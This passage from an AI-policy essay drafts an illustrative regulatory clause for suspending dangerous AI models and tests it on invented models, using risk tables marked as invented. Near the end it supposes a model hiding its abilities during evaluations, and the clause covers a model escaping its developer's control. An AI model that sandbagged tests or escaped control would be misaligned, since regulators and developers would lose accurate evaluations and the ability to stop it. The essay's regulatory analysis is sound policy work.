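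The experiment is only an analogy for catastrophic risk. It was small, and the researchers chose when to introduce faults and how to rate their severity. A firing rate of 72% does not prove that the limits were wrong, because nobody independently established when users' trust was misplaced. But the trial revealed a badly chosen starting value, limits that worked in the wrong order and unreliable records. A regulator would want to find such problems before a law took effect.

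An AI regulator could back-test a trigger on earlier models and incidents, using only what people knew at the time, as Edelstein and colleagues did. If the trigger didn't fire for any of 20 past models that proved harmless, its false-alarm rate would probably be below about 14%. The regulator would also need to test the trigger on cases it hadn't used to set the threshold, because a rule always looks better on the cases used to set it. Nobody can test the detection rate for catastrophes directly, since none has happened, so the closest substitute is to test it on near misses.

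### An illustrative clause

The following example clause combines these ideas. No legislature has proposed it, and its numbers come from the invented costs above.

1. A "catastrophe" is an event, or several events with a common cause, that kills more than 100,000 people or does more than $1 trillion in damage. A model's "added risk" is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe over the next 12 months, compared with a world that lacks this model and all others of similar capability.
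2. The regulator appoints three assessors. Each estimates the added risk separately, as a range and a mean, before seeing any other estimate. The "estimate" is the average of the three means.
3. The company must restrict the model to approved users, monitor its use and notify the regulator within 24 hours if any of these conditions holds: (a) the estimate is at least 0.1%; (b) the model passes the dangerous-capability test in the schedule; (c) at least three precursors with separate causes have occurred in the past 12 months; (d) someone has stolen the model's weights, or the model is running outside the company's control.
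4. The company must withhold or suspend the model if at least two of these conditions hold: the estimate is at least 0.6%; condition (b); condition (c).
5. A condition counts as holding if the company has not supplied the evidence that the schedule requires for it. Otherwise, the company must show that the conditions in paragraph 3 do not hold, and the regulator must show that those in paragraph 4 probably do.
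6. A suspension ends after 90 days unless the regulator renews it on the basis of new estimates. Restrictions end once no condition in paragraph 3 has held for six months and the estimate is below 0.05%.
7. The regulator publishes each decision with the evidence and the thresholds in force. Every year, it tests the thresholds on past models and incidents.

The comparison in paragraph 1 stops companies with equally dangerous models from using one another as an excuse. Unlike California's law, condition (d) covers the theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt yet.

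### Four clauses on the same evidence

Three simpler clauses serve as comparisons. The first suspends a model if the "best estimate" of its added risk is at least 0.4%. The second applies the earlier three-outcome rule to the same limit, and its middle outcome is more tests. The third suspends a model after three incidents in a year.

Here are four invented models. The table includes each model's true risk so that readers can judge the results, but the assessors can't see it. The assessors' uncertainty about the risk follows a lognormal distribution.

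| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True added risk | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Median estimate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 90% range | 0.003% to 3% | 0.003% to 3% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.0005% to 0.05% |
| Mean estimate | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Dangerous-capability test | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Precursors in the past year | 0 | 0 | 5, with separate causes | 0 |

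Models A and D are dangerous, while B and C are safe enough to stay on the market. The clauses produce these results:

| Clause | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | Missed | Correctly allowed | Correctly allowed | Missed |
| Range only | More tests | More tests | Correctly allowed | Missed |
| Count only | Missed | Correctly allowed | Wrongly suspended | Missed |
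| Illustrative clause | Correctly suspended | Wrongly suspended | Wrongly restricted | Missed |

The probability clause misses Model A because it doesn't define "best estimate", so the company can use the median. The range clause leaves A and B undecided and doesn't specify whether the company may release them in the meantime. The count clause misses A because a new model has no record yet, and suspends C because heavy use has caused several minor incidents.

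The illustrative clause suspends Model A, but it also suspends Model B, because the evidence for the two is identical. Under the cost formula, suspending a model with this evidence is still worthwhile on average, since it averts about $2.6 billion more in expected harm than restrictions do and costs $1.8 billion more. That average doesn't help the makers of Model B, whose suspension might be renewed repeatedly because they can't prove that their model is safe.

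The decision also depends on the least certain part of the evidence. If the assessors lowered the top of the range for A and B from 3% to about 2.2% and kept the median, the mean would fall below 0.6% and the suspension would end. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Requiring the capability test as a second condition helps less than it seems to, because the assessors would already have considered the test result in their estimates.

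Because of a drafting mistake, the trigger restricts Model C, even though doing so costs $200 million and averts only about $50 million in expected harm. A limit on precursors per million tasks would probably leave Model C unrestricted, but the clause would then have to require a minimum amount of use before a rate is calculated, as the American reactor rules do.

The probability clause would suspend A and B too if it specified the mean. On this evidence, naming the statistic matters more than most of the extra wording. The extra wording would matter if a company behaved differently, for example if the makers of Model A never ran the capability test. Paragraph 5 would then treat the model as having passed it, and the suspension would stand. Without that paragraph, they could avoid suspension by not testing.

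All four clauses miss Model D. It might have hidden its abilities during the tests, or the assessors might have overlooked the way it could cause harm. The illustrative clause could still restrict the model after release if a theft, an escape or several precursors were discovered, but not if the catastrophe were the first sign of danger.
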